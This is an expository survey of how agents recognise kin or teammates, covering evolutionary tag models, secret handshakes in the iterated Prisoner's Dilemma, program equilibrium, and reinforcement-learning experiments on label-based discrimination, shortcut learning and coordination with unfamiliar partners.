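In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) let agents refuse to help any other agent, including one with the same tag. The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each has one of four tags and two inherited instructions, which determine whether it helps neighbours with the same tag and whether it helps neighbours with a different tag. This gives four strategies: help everyone, help nobody, help only neighbours with the same tag, or help only neighbours with a different tag.

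An agent starts each round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers that chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. An agent that exchanges help with four neighbours therefore has a 20% chance, and one that helps four neighbours and gets nothing back has an 8% chance. Offspring go into an empty cell next to the parent. Each round, every agent has a 10% chance of dying, and one immigrant with random traits arrives.

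By the end of 2,000 rounds, about 75% of agents helped only their own kind, 15% helped everyone, 8% helped nobody and 2% helped only outsiders. Universal helpers competed closely with the agents that favoured their own kind for about 300 rounds, until the grid filled up and groups with different tags met at their borders. There, those that favoured their own kind received help from universal helpers on the other side and gave none in return.

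The main objection is that the grid, not the tags, produces the cooperation. If offspring settle beside their parents, an agent's neighbours are mostly its relatives, so helping neighbours mostly means helping agents that inherited the same strategy. Without tags, about 80% of agents on the grid still cooperate. With tags but no grid, when each agent meets four random others per round, 86% help nobody and only about 10% favour agents with their own tag. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, likewise found more cooperation after removing the groups from the model.

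On the grid, a neighbour with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time. When agents that can detect common descent directly enter the simulation, they come to make up 76% of the population, and agents that rely on the tag shrink to 16%. The tag was a proxy for kinship, much as a team colour is a proxy for shared reward in ordinary team training. It determined which agents were excluded from cooperation but did not create the cooperation itself.

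### Secret handshakes

A handshake is a signal an agent gives through its behavior, unlike a tag, which it has from birth. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players meet for many rounds, players can signal only through their moves, which also earn points. In the usual scoring, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

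In a 200-round match, a player could defect in the first round as a signal, then always cooperate with anyone who also opened with a defection and always defect against anyone else. With its own kind it earns 1 + (199 × 3) = 598, only 2 points less than each player in a pair that cooperates throughout. Against an unconditional cooperator it earns 200 × 5 = 1,000. But an unconditional defector also opens with a defection, so it passes the check by accident. It then exploits its partner's cooperation for 199 rounds, earning 1 + (199 × 5) = 996 and leaving the partner with 1.

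One repair is for the player to keep its one-move signal but defect permanently if its partner defects after the signal. Another is to use a longer signal, such as cooperating and then defecting, which an unconditional defector fails on the first move. The table gives the player's score and then the opponent's. Tit for tat, one of the opponents, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

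| Opponent | Signal D, then trust | Signal D, retaliate if betrayed | Signal C then D, then trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own kind | 598, 598 | 598, 598 | 598, 598 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1,000, 0 | 1,000, 0 | 998, 3 |
| Tit for tat | 204, 199 | 204, 199 | 206, 201 |
| Unconditional defector | 1, 996 | 199, 204 | 199, 204 |
| Copies the signal, then always defects | 1, 996 | 199, 204 | 4, 994 |

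Members lose no additional points with each other by using the longer signal, because it still contains only one defection. The signal protects against accidental matches but not against a deliberate imitator, who gets 994 points. Retaliation limits the loss in both cases to a single round. With retaliation, the handshake determines whom to try cooperating with first, and later behaviour determines whether the cooperation continues.

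The row for tit for tat shows that a player relying on a handshake also rejects willing partners who don't know the signal. Tit for tat would have cooperated throughout, and each player would have scored 600 points, but the handshaker treats it as a stranger and both end up with about 200.

*Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (Robson, 1990) introduced the idea of the secret handshake. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a few mutants cannot displace once nearly everybody plays it. Some games have several such strategies, and a population can get stuck with a poor one. Robson introduced a mutant that sends a signal without reducing its payoff and watches for the same signal in others. It plays a better strategy with other mutants and the population's usual strategy with everyone else, so it never does worse than the residents and does better whenever it meets another mutant.

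How long the gain lasts depends on the game. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose a new standard, 1 each if both choose the old one, and nothing if they differ. Everyone starts with the old standard, and nobody gains by switching alone. If handshakers make up a share h of the population, they earn an average of 1 + h per meeting, while the residents earn 1. An imitator that gives the signal and then chooses the old standard gets nothing from handshakers, so it earns only 1 − h. Faking the signal brings no advantage in this game because both players want the same outcome.

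In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, faking does pay. Let handshakers be a share h, imitators a share m, and plain defectors the rest. With the scores above, the average earnings per meeting are:

- plain defector: 1
- handshaker: 3h + 0m + (1 − h − m) = 1 + 2h − m
- imitator: 5h + (1 − h) = 1 + 4h

Imitators earn more than handshakers as long as any handshakers exist, so Robson concluded that handshakes bring only temporary cooperation in the one-round game. In the repeated game, where players can retaliate, the same argument seemed to imply that cooperation would inevitably evolve in the end.

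Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that once the imitators have taken over, everyone defects, which lets a new group with a different handshake arise. The population therefore cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutation becomes very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In some cases, a larger reward for betraying a cooperator raises the level of cooperation.

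### A team of sixty programs

Researchers at the University of Southampton deliberately used a handshake in a 2004 tournament of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. They entered about 60 programs and took the top three places. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how the programs recognised each other by an agreed sequence of opening moves. After those moves, most of the programs did not try to score well themselves. A helper that recognised one of the team's chosen winners cooperated while the winner defected, which gave the winner 5 points a round instead of 3. The helpers defected against outsiders to keep down the scores of the winners' rivals. Many of the helpers finished near the bottom.

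These are the hand-written programs most similar to team-trained agents, because their common aim was for one of them to win. They had no team label, so the handshake was their only way to find out which other programs already shared that aim. It also let a program distinguish a teammate from a stranger that merely cooperated, which matters when the tournament ranks players against each other.

Some rounds of play included noise, which flips moves at random, so a teammate could fail the check by chance. *Error-Correcting Codes* (title shortened), a chapter by Rogers and colleagues, applies a method that engineers use for noisy telephone and radio links. The sender adds redundant symbols so that the receiver can recover the message despite a few errors. The simplest such code repeats every move three times and takes the majority. If noise flips 10% of moves, the majority is wrong only 2.8%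 of the time. The repetition lengthens the opening, during which the team is signalling instead of scoring.

### Handshakes that nobody designed

Southampton's programmers wrote their handshake in advance, but Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* that simulated evolution can produce one that nobody designed. They compared 164 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, from tit for tat to small neural networks, in a Moran process.

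A Moran process keeps the population at a fixed size N. In each round, every member plays a match against every other. The program then picks a parent with probability proportional to its total score, and a copy of the parent replaces a member chosen uniformly at random. The rounds repeat until only one strategy is left. A strategy's fixation probability is the probability that it is the one left. If scores made no difference, a strategy that started with i of the N members would have a fixation probability of i/N.

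The one-defection player from the table shows how this works. Put one of them among thirteen copies of tit for tat. It averages 204 points a match. Each tit-for-tat player gets 600 from its twelve matches with its own kind and 199 from the one with the newcomer, for an average of 569. The newcomer's chance of being the next parent is 2.7%, compared with 7.1% if scores didn't matter. Let f_k and g_k be the average scores of newcomers and residents when there are k newcomers. The newcomer's fixation probability is then

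x₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} Π_{k=1}^{j} g_k/f_k),

which comes to 0.5%. If thirteen handshakers face one tit-for-tat player instead, the handshakers survive with a probability of 99.5%. The same strategy is hopeless as an invader and almost immovable once it is in the majority, because its score depends on how many of its own kind it meets. In a population of two, it has no kin to meet and needs only to outscore its single opponent. Its chance is then 204/403, or 51%.

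Knight and colleagues ran all 13,366 pairs of strategies this way, in populations of 2 to 14. Each strategy started as a lone invader, as half of the population, or as a majority facing one invader. Some of the strategies had already been trained by an evolutionary algorithm that kept the variants with the highest average score against a range of opponents. For this study, the researchers trained three more, TF1, TF2 and TF3, to have a high fixation probability when they started as half of the population.

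TF1, TF2 and TF3 are finite state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a few states, and its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. TF1 and TF2 have 16 states each, and TF3 has 8. Training took fewer than 50 generations against a pool of 150 opponents.

TF1 learned to open with two cooperations and a defection. If the opponent does the same, the two cooperate until one of them defects again. TF2 opens with a cooperation and a defection, and against itself it defects once more before settling into cooperation. The training did not specify a signal. Defecting early benefits a player only because copies of it recognize the defection as a signal, and the algorithm learned such moves without help despite their initial disadvantage. TF3 has no handshake. It will cooperate with any strategy, but after a few defections it stops cooperating for the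 rest of the match.

The table ranks five of the 164 strategies in populations of 14. Collective Strategy, which is human-designed, cooperates on its first move and defects on its second. If a partner later defects against it, it defects permanently.

| Strategy | Selected or designed for | Handshake | Rank as invader | Rank as resister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 | Highest total score | None apparent | 1 | Below 16 |
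| TF3 | Fixation, with 1% noise | None | 16 | 13 |
| Collective Strategy | Evolutionary contests | C, D | 23 | 1 |
| TF2 | Fixation | C, D, D with itself | 30 | 3 |
| TF1 | Fixation | C, C, D | 46 | 2 |

The best invaders were strategies that evolution had selected for their total score. They generally do not defect first, because a lone newcomer has to score well against other strategies. Starting from a single member, Evolved FSM 16 took over the population 21% of the time on average, about three times the neutral rate. The strategies that best resisted invasion all used handshakes. Collective Strategy held off a lone invader in 99.84% of cases, TF1 in 99.73% and TF2 in 99.49%, compared with 92.9% by chance. An older strategy called Handshake uses a similar signal but never retaliates once a partner has passed the handshake. It resisted invasion in 98.12% of cases, so it lost to invaders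 more than ten times as often as Collective Strategy did.

Knight and colleagues conclude that the goal of the training caused the handshakes, but the two training programmes also differed in which opponents a strategy met. A strategy that starts as half of the population keeps meeting copies of itself, whereas one that trains for total score against other strategies has no copies to signal to. The goal is also not sufficient, since TF3 was trained for the same goal and developed no handshake. TF3 trained with 1% noise, a smaller population and fewer states. Any of these might explain the difference, and three trained machines are too few to tell which.

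What evolved is closer to a behavioural convention than to the self-recognition in their paper's title. TF2 also cooperates with Fortress3 and Fortress4, two other strategies in the study, because they use a similar opening, even though they are not copies of TF2 and have different internal rules. None of the top resisters acts at random, which the researchers attribute to the need to behave consistently with copies of oneself. A copy that made one random move in the opening would not be recognised by other copies.

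### Programs that cooperate with copies

A cheat can copy a tag or an opening without copying the behaviour that usually follows, but not if the players compare entire programs. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a one-round game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

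A program can cooperate if the other player's program has exactly the same text and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A player can't exploit the program by copying its text, because an exact copy follows the same rule.

The test is too strict. Renaming a variable or adding a blank line changes a program's text but not its behaviour, and the two versions then defect against each other for 1 point each. Comparing neural networks number by number has the same problem. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections reorders the parameters but leaves every output the same, so the comparison would classify the two networks as different. Testing for equivalent behaviour instead doesn't solve the problem in general, because no program can decide for every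 possible pair of programs whether they always give the same output.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoided the comparison in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's text, that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. Each decides based on what the other will do to it, so resemblance no longer matters. But the proof requires a program whose behaviour follows from its text in a form that a theorem prover can handle, and a network with millions of parameters is far from meeting this requirement.

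*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) also bases cooperation on resemblance, but treats it as a matter of degree. Its two players observe only one number, which indicates how different they are. A player might cooperate when the number is below some threshold and defect when it is above. The paper proves that this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's programs, if it measures the right kind of difference.

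This can work even when the number is noisy. Suppose, for example, that each player's whole policy is its threshold, and each observes the difference between the two thresholds plus its own random error, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 2/3, the true difference is zero, and each player cooperates with probability 2/3. With the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0, each earns 2.56 on average, compared with 1 if both always defect.

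Now one player lowers its threshold by 0.1 to defect more often. The two players now differ by 0.1, so both observe larger numbers. The other player's chance of cooperating falls by 0.1, to 0.57. The cheat's chance falls by 0.2, once for the lower threshold and once for the larger difference, to 0.47. Its average score drops to 2.54. It can't become more hostile without also becoming less similar to the other player, which responds by cooperating less.

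In this example, the protection holds for thresholds up to 2/3, but higher thresholds are not stable. If both players start at 0.9, each earns 2.89, but one that drops to 0.8 earns 2.94 because it gains more from the extra defections than it loses in cooperation. A graded test therefore tolerates small differences that would ruin an exact comparison, but it allows some cheating unless the players give up some cooperation.

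Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play this sort of game. They first trained each network to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies, then let the networks adapt to one another. With this initial training, simple learning methods could reach cooperation. However, the experimenters gave the networks an accurate number for how different the players were, while a language model told that it faces a copy has only that statement to rely on.

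### From small strategies to trained networks

In most of these models, the designer decides in advance which sign an agent can use. Riolo's agents see only a tag. Players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma see only moves, so they have to signal through their moves. Knight and colleagues remark that a good invader has to be generally cooperative if it has no handshake, identifying label or knowledge of the population. They did not test whether handshakes would still evolve if players also had a reliable label. A team-trained agent usually receives such a label, and reading it doesn't use up moves as a handshake does.

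The agents also change differently. In a Moran process, a strategy succeeds by replacing others, so it benefits from helping its copies wherever they are. Reinforcement learning favours only what the designers reward, which in self-play rules out helping every copy, because some copies are opponents. The evolved handshakes are therefore evidence that training can produce recognition where recognition is rewarded, but they are a poor guide to how often it will do so in team games. Entrants in the Melting Pot contest, a later competition for agents in mixed groups, also used handshakes.

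TF1 has only 16 states, so Knight and colleagues could draw every one and point to the state at which mutual cooperation begins. Nobody can do this for the Dota 2 network, which has 159 million parameters. A researcher looking for a handshake there would have to infer it from play, and a brief pause or turn before two players cooperate could be a signal, a way to avoid an obstacle or a leftover of training.

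Similarity is also harder to measure in larger policies. In the threshold example, one number describes the whole policy, so comparing two policies' numbers reveals any difference. Two large networks can agree in every position a tester tries and still differ in the next one. Whether they count as similar then depends on which positions the tester chose, and a measure that suits ordinary play might miss the difference that determines whether one attacks the other.

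The tag models have no action for attacking another player. A player that fails the test loses a donation or receives a defection. These models can explain why an agent would help only its own kind, but not why an agent in a combat game would shoot a stranger rather than ignore or avoid it.

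## Experiments that separate colour from behaviour

The evolutionary models mostly gave players a single sign. To find out which sign a trained network relies on, an experimenter has to give it at least two that conflict. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) did this with colour and behaviour. Statistical discrimination is economists' term for judging people by a visible trait that correlates with the quality that matters, as when an employer who can't yet see how applicants work goes by the school they attended.

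### The boat race

Six players stand on a river bank with three boats, and apples are on the far side. A boat moves only with two players in it, so everyone needs a partner before each race. Players have 65 time steps to pair up and 230 to row across. Nobody can force their way into a boat once two players have taken it, and anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

In the boat, a player can paddle or flail. Two paddlers move the boat one square every three steps. Flailing has a 10% chance per step of moving the boat, whatever the partner does, and a partner who is paddling loses half a point. Paddling is therefore worthwhile only with another paddler. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by flailing when the partner paddles. A player who joined three paddlers and two flailers averaged about 800 points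 by always paddling and about 490 by always flailing.

Each player is purple or teal and keeps that colour across episodes. It also wears a badge of four dark or white pixels, which identifies it for a single episode. Neither the colour nor the badge shows how the player rows, but an agent that has watched a player row can use the badge to find that player again before the next race.

The researchers first trained bots to row in one fixed way, with a bonus of 5 for the assigned stroke and a penalty of 5 for the other. They then froze the bots and formed communities of 20, each with

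- n purple paddlers and 10 − n purple flailers
- 10 − n teal paddlers and n teal flailers.

In every community, half the bots paddle and half are purple, so communities differ only in how colour relates to paddling. At n = 5, a bot's colour doesn't predict whether it paddles. At n = 10, every purple bot paddles and every teal bot flails, and at n = 0 the reverse is true.

A new learner trains in one community, where it meets five randomly drawn bots in each episode. The test consists of 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour is unrelated to how they row. A learner that still prefers purple partners in the test is following a rule that no longer works.

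The researchers trained 176 learners. They used two learning algorithms, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO, each with and without a memory module called an LSTM. Episodes had either two races or eight. For each combination, they trained one purple and one teal learner in each of the 11 communities.

### The discrimination index

For a given race, such as the last one of each test episode, the researchers counted how often the learner shared a boat with each kind of bot. P_pc is the number of times its partner was a purple cooperator (a paddler), P_td the number of times it was a teal defector (a flailer), and so on. The discrimination index is

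D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|.

The two added terms measure how differently the learner treats the colours when behaviour is the same, and the two subtracted terms measure how differently it treats the behaviours when colour is the same. The index is positive when the learner chooses more by colour and negative when it chooses more by behaviour.

Suppose a learner always picks a purple partner and ignores behaviour. In 50 races it would ride with about 25 purple cooperators and 25 purple defectors, so

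D = |25 − 0| + |25 − 0| − |25 − 25| − |0 − 0| = 50.

A learner that always picks a cooperator and ignores colour would ride with about 25 purple and 25 teal cooperators, so

D = |25 − 25| + |0 − 0| − |25 − 0| − |25 − 0| = −50.

Real scores are less extreme, because chance seldom splits the partners evenly and sometimes no partner of the preferred kind is available. If the colour-only learner happened to get 29 cooperators and 21 defectors, its index would be 42. In simulations, agents that chose only by colour mostly scored between 28 and 48, agents that chose only by behaviour between −48 and −28, and agents that chose at random between −10 and 10.

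An index of zero is ambiguous. A learner that used both signs and rode with a purple cooperator all 50 times would score 50 + 0 − 50 − 0 = 0, the same as a learner that chose at random. The index shows which sign has more influence, but not how much influence the two have together.

### What the learners went by

On average, every type of learner chose more by colour than by behaviour.

| Memory | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
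|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only the learners with memory relied less on colour by the end of an episode than at the start. With eight races, their average index fell from 6.8 to 4.6, while that of learners without memory rose from 8.7 to 13.2. The final average of 4.6 is low partly because it includes learners from communities where colour revealed little or nothing. Every learner from a strongly biased community chose by colour, and many did so about as consistently as a simulated agent that used only colour.

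Longer episodes lowered the index even in the first race, before a learner could have seen anyone row. The first choice of partner is half of all choices in a two-race episode but only an eighth in an eight-race one, so learners in longer episodes probably had less reason to learn the colour rule.

The learners gave up a lot of reward. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues derived what four policies would earn in a simplified game where two cooperators get 3 each and a cooperator paired with a defector gets 0. The totals below assume that half of the potential partners cooperate, as in the test.

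| Policy | Two races | Eight races |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by colour every time | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Choose by colour, keep a cooperator, replace a defector | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Choose by colour once, then only cooperators | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Choose only cooperators from the start | 6.0 | 24.0 |

Over eight races, choosing by colour every time earns 8 × (0.5 × 3) = 12. An agent that watches everyone during the first race and then picks only cooperators earns 1.5 + (7 × 3) = 22.5. Even staying with a good partner would earn 21. The learners, including those with memory, behaved most like an agent that chooses by colour.

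Some of the learners also rowed badly, which may have made their partners matter less, because a player who flails makes about the same progress with any partner. The A3C learners with memory flailed about twice as often as they paddled, while random rowing would produce three flails for every paddle. But poor rowing can't be the main reason learners failed to ignore colour, because the V-MPO learners with memory also failed, and they paddled more than twice as often as they flailed.

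### A gradual response to an unreliable colour

The learners' reliance on colour grew roughly linearly with the strength of the link between colour and paddling during training. In theory, the reliance of an agent that maximises reward should instead jump as soon as the link is strong enough to detect, and then stay level. In the community with n = 6, for example, 60% of purple bots and 40% of teal bots paddle. With the payoffs above, a first partner is worth 1.8 on average if purple and 1.2 if teal. Always choosing purple would therefore earn 1.8, while choosing purple 60% of the time would earn 1.56. The agent should always choose purple in the first race, just as it should at n = 9.

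Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the learners hedge because each episode contains only a small random sample of the community. At n = 6, teal cooperators outnumber purple ones among the five bots in 24% of episodes, compared with 1.4% at n = 9. An ideal agent would still choose purple every time, because it can't tell before the first race which sort of episode it is in. But a network that adjusts its parameters a little after each batch of episodes gets conflicting evidence at n = 6 and nearly consistent evidence at n = 9. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a 2026 paper on linear and other neural networks, found that a network picks up a misleading cue more readily when the cue correlates more strongly with the right answer.

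In ordinary team training, colour predicts team membership perfectly, which corresponds to the extreme ends of the boat-race scale. If the straight-line relationship also holds here, these agents should rely on labels about as heavily as they can. Making the label wrong in some training matches should reduce this reliance roughly in proportion to how often it is wrong.

### Why the easier sign wins

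A feature's influence on a network depends both on how reliably it indicates the right answer in training and on how easily the network can extract it from its input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these predictivity and availability. Shortcut learning is over-reliance on a more available feature at the expense of a more predictive one. In the boat race, colour is visible in a single frame, but to choose by behaviour an agent has to watch several crews, work out who is paddling, remember four-pixel badges and look for them before the next race.

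The harder rule also brings less extra reward as colour becomes more reliable. If a partner of the preferred colour cooperates with probability ρ, watching everyone and then choosing only cooperators earns 7 × (1 − ρ) × 3 points more than choosing by colour in the simplified eight-race game. The difference is 10.5 points when ρ is 0.5, 4.2 when it is 0.8 and 2.1 when it is 0.9. A learner trained where ρ is 0.9 therefore has little to gain from the harder rule, but is then tested in a community where the rule brings five times as much extra reward.

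Choosing partners by colour also limits what an agent can learn, because an agent that always rides with purple players seldom finds out that some teal players row well. *Bad Habits*, a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning, introduced the term "policy confounding" for a related problem, in which an agent's own policy produces misleading correlations in what it observes. Its successor, *Breaking Habits* (2025), describes the resulting habits as effective only in the situations the agent's behaviour usually leads to. In the boat race, the experimenters created the correlation, but the agent's choices hide the exceptions to it.

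Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, tested whether the difficulty of judging behaviour was the obstacle by making good behaviour easy to see. They retrained eight-race learners with a crown over every player that had paddled in at least 75% of its strokes in the latest race. When the crown stayed visible until the next choice of partner, the learners on average chose more by behaviour than by colour in the last race, except in the community where colour and behaviour matched perfectly and the crown added no information. Crowns that faded early helped much less, since the learner then had to remember who had worn one. Memory without crowns did not solve the problem in these experiments either.

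However, the crown is also a visible mark. The learners had found a more accurate label, but the experiment doesn't show that they could judge behaviour without one, and they would presumably still rely on the crown if it were misleading.

A network can rely on a group label over individual identity even when it receives both equally directly. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a buyer network to guess whether each seller was bringing wood or stone. A sale went through only if the guess was right. The buyer received only a 16-digit code unique to each seller. With random codes, it learned to predict individual sellers' skills 95% of the time. The researchers then used three of the digits as a group label. In a mostly woodcutter group, woodcutters outnumbered miners by two to one.

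The buyer learned the group rule before it learned about individuals. In a population of 100, it mostly predicted the minority members' own skills, but in a population of 600 it judged them almost entirely by group. Miners in the woodcutting group then began to bring wood, because nobody bought their stone. When the researchers replaced all the sellers in stages with new ones whose skills were unrelated to the label, the group pattern grew stronger. A new, untrained buyer also learned it. By then the label did predict what sellers would bring, because earlier reliance on it had made it accurate.

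### Shortcuts in other tasks

An agent can use another player's behaviour as a shortcut, just as it can use colour. In the video game Pong, the opposing paddle follows the ball, so an agent can return the ball by watching the paddle instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that such an agent will miss the ball once its opponent moves differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that agents relied on shortcuts with every learning algorithm tested, and that they failed on simplified versions of games they had mastered. An agent that uses behaviour to choose whom to help could be relying on a similarly superficial shortcut.

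Language models trained by reinforcement learning learn shortcuts too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on factual questions, which called for web search, and on mathematics, which called for running code. The factual questions came with an irrelevant pair of answer tags. When a mathematics question had the same tags, the agent searched the web.

That test has the same logic as a label swap, and *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) expresses it as an equation. Let u be the feature that ought to determine an action a, and v the shortcut. A policy free of the shortcut satisfies

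P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

which means that changing v while u stays the same leaves the probabilities of its actions unchanged. For a team-trained agent, v could be the label and u the evidence of whose gains the other agent shares.

### A colour preference without a reward for it

Colour predicted something useful during training in the boat race, but Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, found that agents can prefer a colour that has never predicted anything. They trained eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network. The agents collected coloured resources and earned reward by interacting with another agent that had collected similar ones. An agent's colour did not affect the reward, but agents spent about half of their episodes only with their own colour and the rest in mixed groups, typically six of one colour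 and two of the other.

The researchers put a frozen copy of an agent in a small arena with two motionless agents, one red and one blue, and recorded which it approached. Neither of the two did anything, so their behaviour could not influence the choice. Agents preferred the one that matched their own colour. The likely reason is familiarity, since a red agent has collected more of its rewards from red partners and learns sooner that approaching them leads to reward.

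The preference faded with further training if agents of the two colours ever mixed, and it was weaker when the shades were more alike. It remained very strong when a wall kept the two groups apart but let them see each other. When the arena's layout made most encounters between agents of different colours, the preference disappeared, except in agents that had never met the other colour. So the agents needed rewarding contact to lose the preference, which competition between teams doesn't provide.

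Köster and colleagues then made one agent of each colour a worse partner by making interactions with it freeze both players for longer. Agents could tell individuals apart by a single distinctive pixel on each. When the extra delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner of their own colour but had more trouble identifying the one of the other colour. This gap tended to be larger in runs with a stronger colour preference.

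### Same partner, different behaviour

An experimenter can also keep a partner's appearance the same and change its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. They replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and lost points at each wrong sphere, even though its observations included those losses.

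*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the 2022 paper that introduced this agent, attributes such behaviour to training with only near-perfect experts and suggests adding bots that make mistakes or have different objectives. Shah and colleagues report a similar remedy in a simpler game. An agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, switched to collecting apples.

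The agent in the sphere game relied on its partner's role and ignored evidence that the partner had become harmful. But the game had only one other player, so the agent never had to distinguish a partner from an opponent. A team-trained agent that regularly meets both might give more weight to what other players do.

### The missing label swap

None of these learners belonged to a fixed team with a shared reward, and none could attack. In the boat race, a paddler of the wrong colour lost a potential partner and, at worst, its place in the episode. Learners of both colours also trained in communities where the other colour paddled, so they followed "the colour that rows well", not "my colour". The experiment shows that agents rely on a label even when a better guide is available, but it doesn't show whether they would become hostile because of it.

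A direct test would exchange team labels in a network trained to play team against team. No such experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does shuffle labels, but among language-model agents that received their identities in a prompt. Studies of agents trained by reinforcement learning come close in other ways:

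- In their soccer experiment, Liu and colleagues varied where teammates and opponents stood but did not put a teammate's data in an opponent's place.
- *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) altered red players' internal estimates in capture the flag, such as which way another player was facing and where a flag was. The effects on the score suggested which player was attacking and which was defending. The alterations did not touch team membership.
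- *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas* (2022) proposes letting agents change teams during the apple-picking and river-cleaning game. Members of a team share all rewards equally, so an agent that changes team changes its interests as well as its label.

The boat-race index would work for attacks too. Suppose an experimenter assigns labels at random in a game that permits friendly fire, then counts 100 attacks by the target's label and true side. An agent that goes only by the label would attack about 50 teammates and 50 opponents, all with the enemy label, for an index of 100. An agent that goes only by the true side would attack about 50 opponents with each label, for an index of −100. The test is fair only if the agent can recognise the true side without the label, for example by which goal a player shoots at. Otherwise, it can do no better than follow the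 false label.

Testing whether agents rely on colour or behaviour takes more than one trained network, because the feature an agent picks up can vary between training runs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, which appears in both the red and green channels of an image, and then let them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference.

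## Tests with mixed and unfamiliar teams

Mixed-team tests keep the labels correct but replace some of the players with humans or with agents from another training run or research group. A label swap, by contrast, changes only what an agent observes. Researchers have run many mixed-team tests, mostly to find out whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners at all.

A trained agent and an unfamiliar teammate can do badly together for two different reasons. If an unfamiliar player replaces B in the soccer example, A might cross the ball to where B would have been, with nobody there to receive it, or A might tackle the new player. Both hurt Blue, but only the tackle means that A has mistaken its teammate for an opponent. The final score doesn't show which mistake A made, so interpreting it requires knowing what each test allowed the agents to do and what it rewarded.

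### Why separately trained agents fail together

A self-play score is what agents earn with the partners they trained with. To get a cross-play score, researchers run the same training method several times from different random starting points, then pair agents from different runs. Either run can supply the first player, so the score for runs 1 and 2 is the average of both arrangements:

XP(1, 2) = ½ [J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²)]

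J is a pair's average score. The subscript gives the run an agent comes from, and the superscript gives its seat in the game. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) interpret a large gap between the two scores as a sign that agents rely too much on arbitrary conventions.

Even a game with a single move can produce such a gap. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players choose an action at the same time and both receive the payoff shown.

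| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Play 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Play 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play leads a pair to settle by chance on action 1 or action 2, and either one earns the pair 2. Two players from different runs match about half the time and clash the other half, which earns them −2, so they average 0. They would have earned 1 by always playing action 3. They clash because each player chooses the action that would have been best with its usual partner, not because either is hostile.

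### How Other-Play removes private conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied how to train agents to work with strangers without practising together first. They call this problem zero-shot coordination. In their simplest example, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

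Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Two strangers who each picked one of those nine at random would match a ninth of the time and earn 0.11 on average. They would do better by both choosing the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out from the rules.

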